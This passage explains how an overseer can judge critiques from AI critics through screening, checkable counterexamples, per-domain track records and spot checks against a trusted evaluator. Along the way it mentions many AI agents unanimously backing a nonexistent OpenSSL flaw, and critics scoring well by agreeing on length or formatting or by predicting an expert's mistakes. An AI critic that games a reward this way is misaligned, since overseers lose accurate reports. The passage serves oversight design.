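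Screening takes little effort and works best as a first step. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested it on warnings from a company's automatic bug finder. The best method judged 93% to 94% of the warnings correctly, but its recall was below the 90% the company expected, so people still had to review some warnings by hand. An overseer can move rejected critiques to the back of the queue instead of deleting them, and occasionally check a few.

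Requiring checkable claims protects against mistakes that many critics share. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, including some told to look for objections, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a particular security flaw. A single test showed that the flaw didn't exist. But asking for more evidence can change the verdicts. In Farrag's study, models rejected 10.6% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 16.0% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. With corrected labels, the shares were 3.7% and 5.9%.

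Separate track records for each domain matter when critics have different strengths. In Pisupati and colleagues' data, 63% of a Qwen judge's critiques were fully correct in customer service and 43% in data analysis. For an OpenAI open-weight judge, the figures were 58% and 60%, so the better judge depended on the domain. The data-analysis figures come from only 44 and 55 critiques, so the reversal could be partly due to chance. LLM Jury-on-Demand takes the same approach further by predicting reliability for each case, which needs even more data.

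A strong check can make up for a new critic's lack of a track record. Suppose the engineer thinks a newcomer's reports are as likely to be wrong as right. With the invented rates from the first example, a working counterexample raises the probability that its report is correct from 0.50 to 0.96. If an established critic's reports are right 95% of the time but it offers no counterexample for this one, the probability is 0.91. Random audits can meanwhile give the newcomer a track record.

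Questions that are never resolved are harder, because nothing can confirm the final verdict. One option is *peer prediction*, which scores critics by how their reports relate to one another's. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) proposes a way to compare such methods with checks against known answers, which may cost much more. But critics can agree on something irrelevant. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) gives the example of students who grade one another's essays and could all base their marks on length or formatting without reading them. The paper proves that no scheme based only on the graders' reports can guarantee that honest effort earns the highest reward.

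The researchers propose that a trusted evaluator mark a random sample of the essays. Students earn a reward for agreeing with the evaluator on those essays and a fixed amount for the rest. For all the peer-prediction methods the researchers considered, this needs fewer trusted marks than a scheme that also rewards agreement among students. An overseer could likewise pay an expert to examine a random sample of critiques of a nuclear-waste plan, and reward critics for agreeing with the expert. Since nobody would know the right answer, the critics would do best to predict the expert's opinion, including the expert's likely mistakes.
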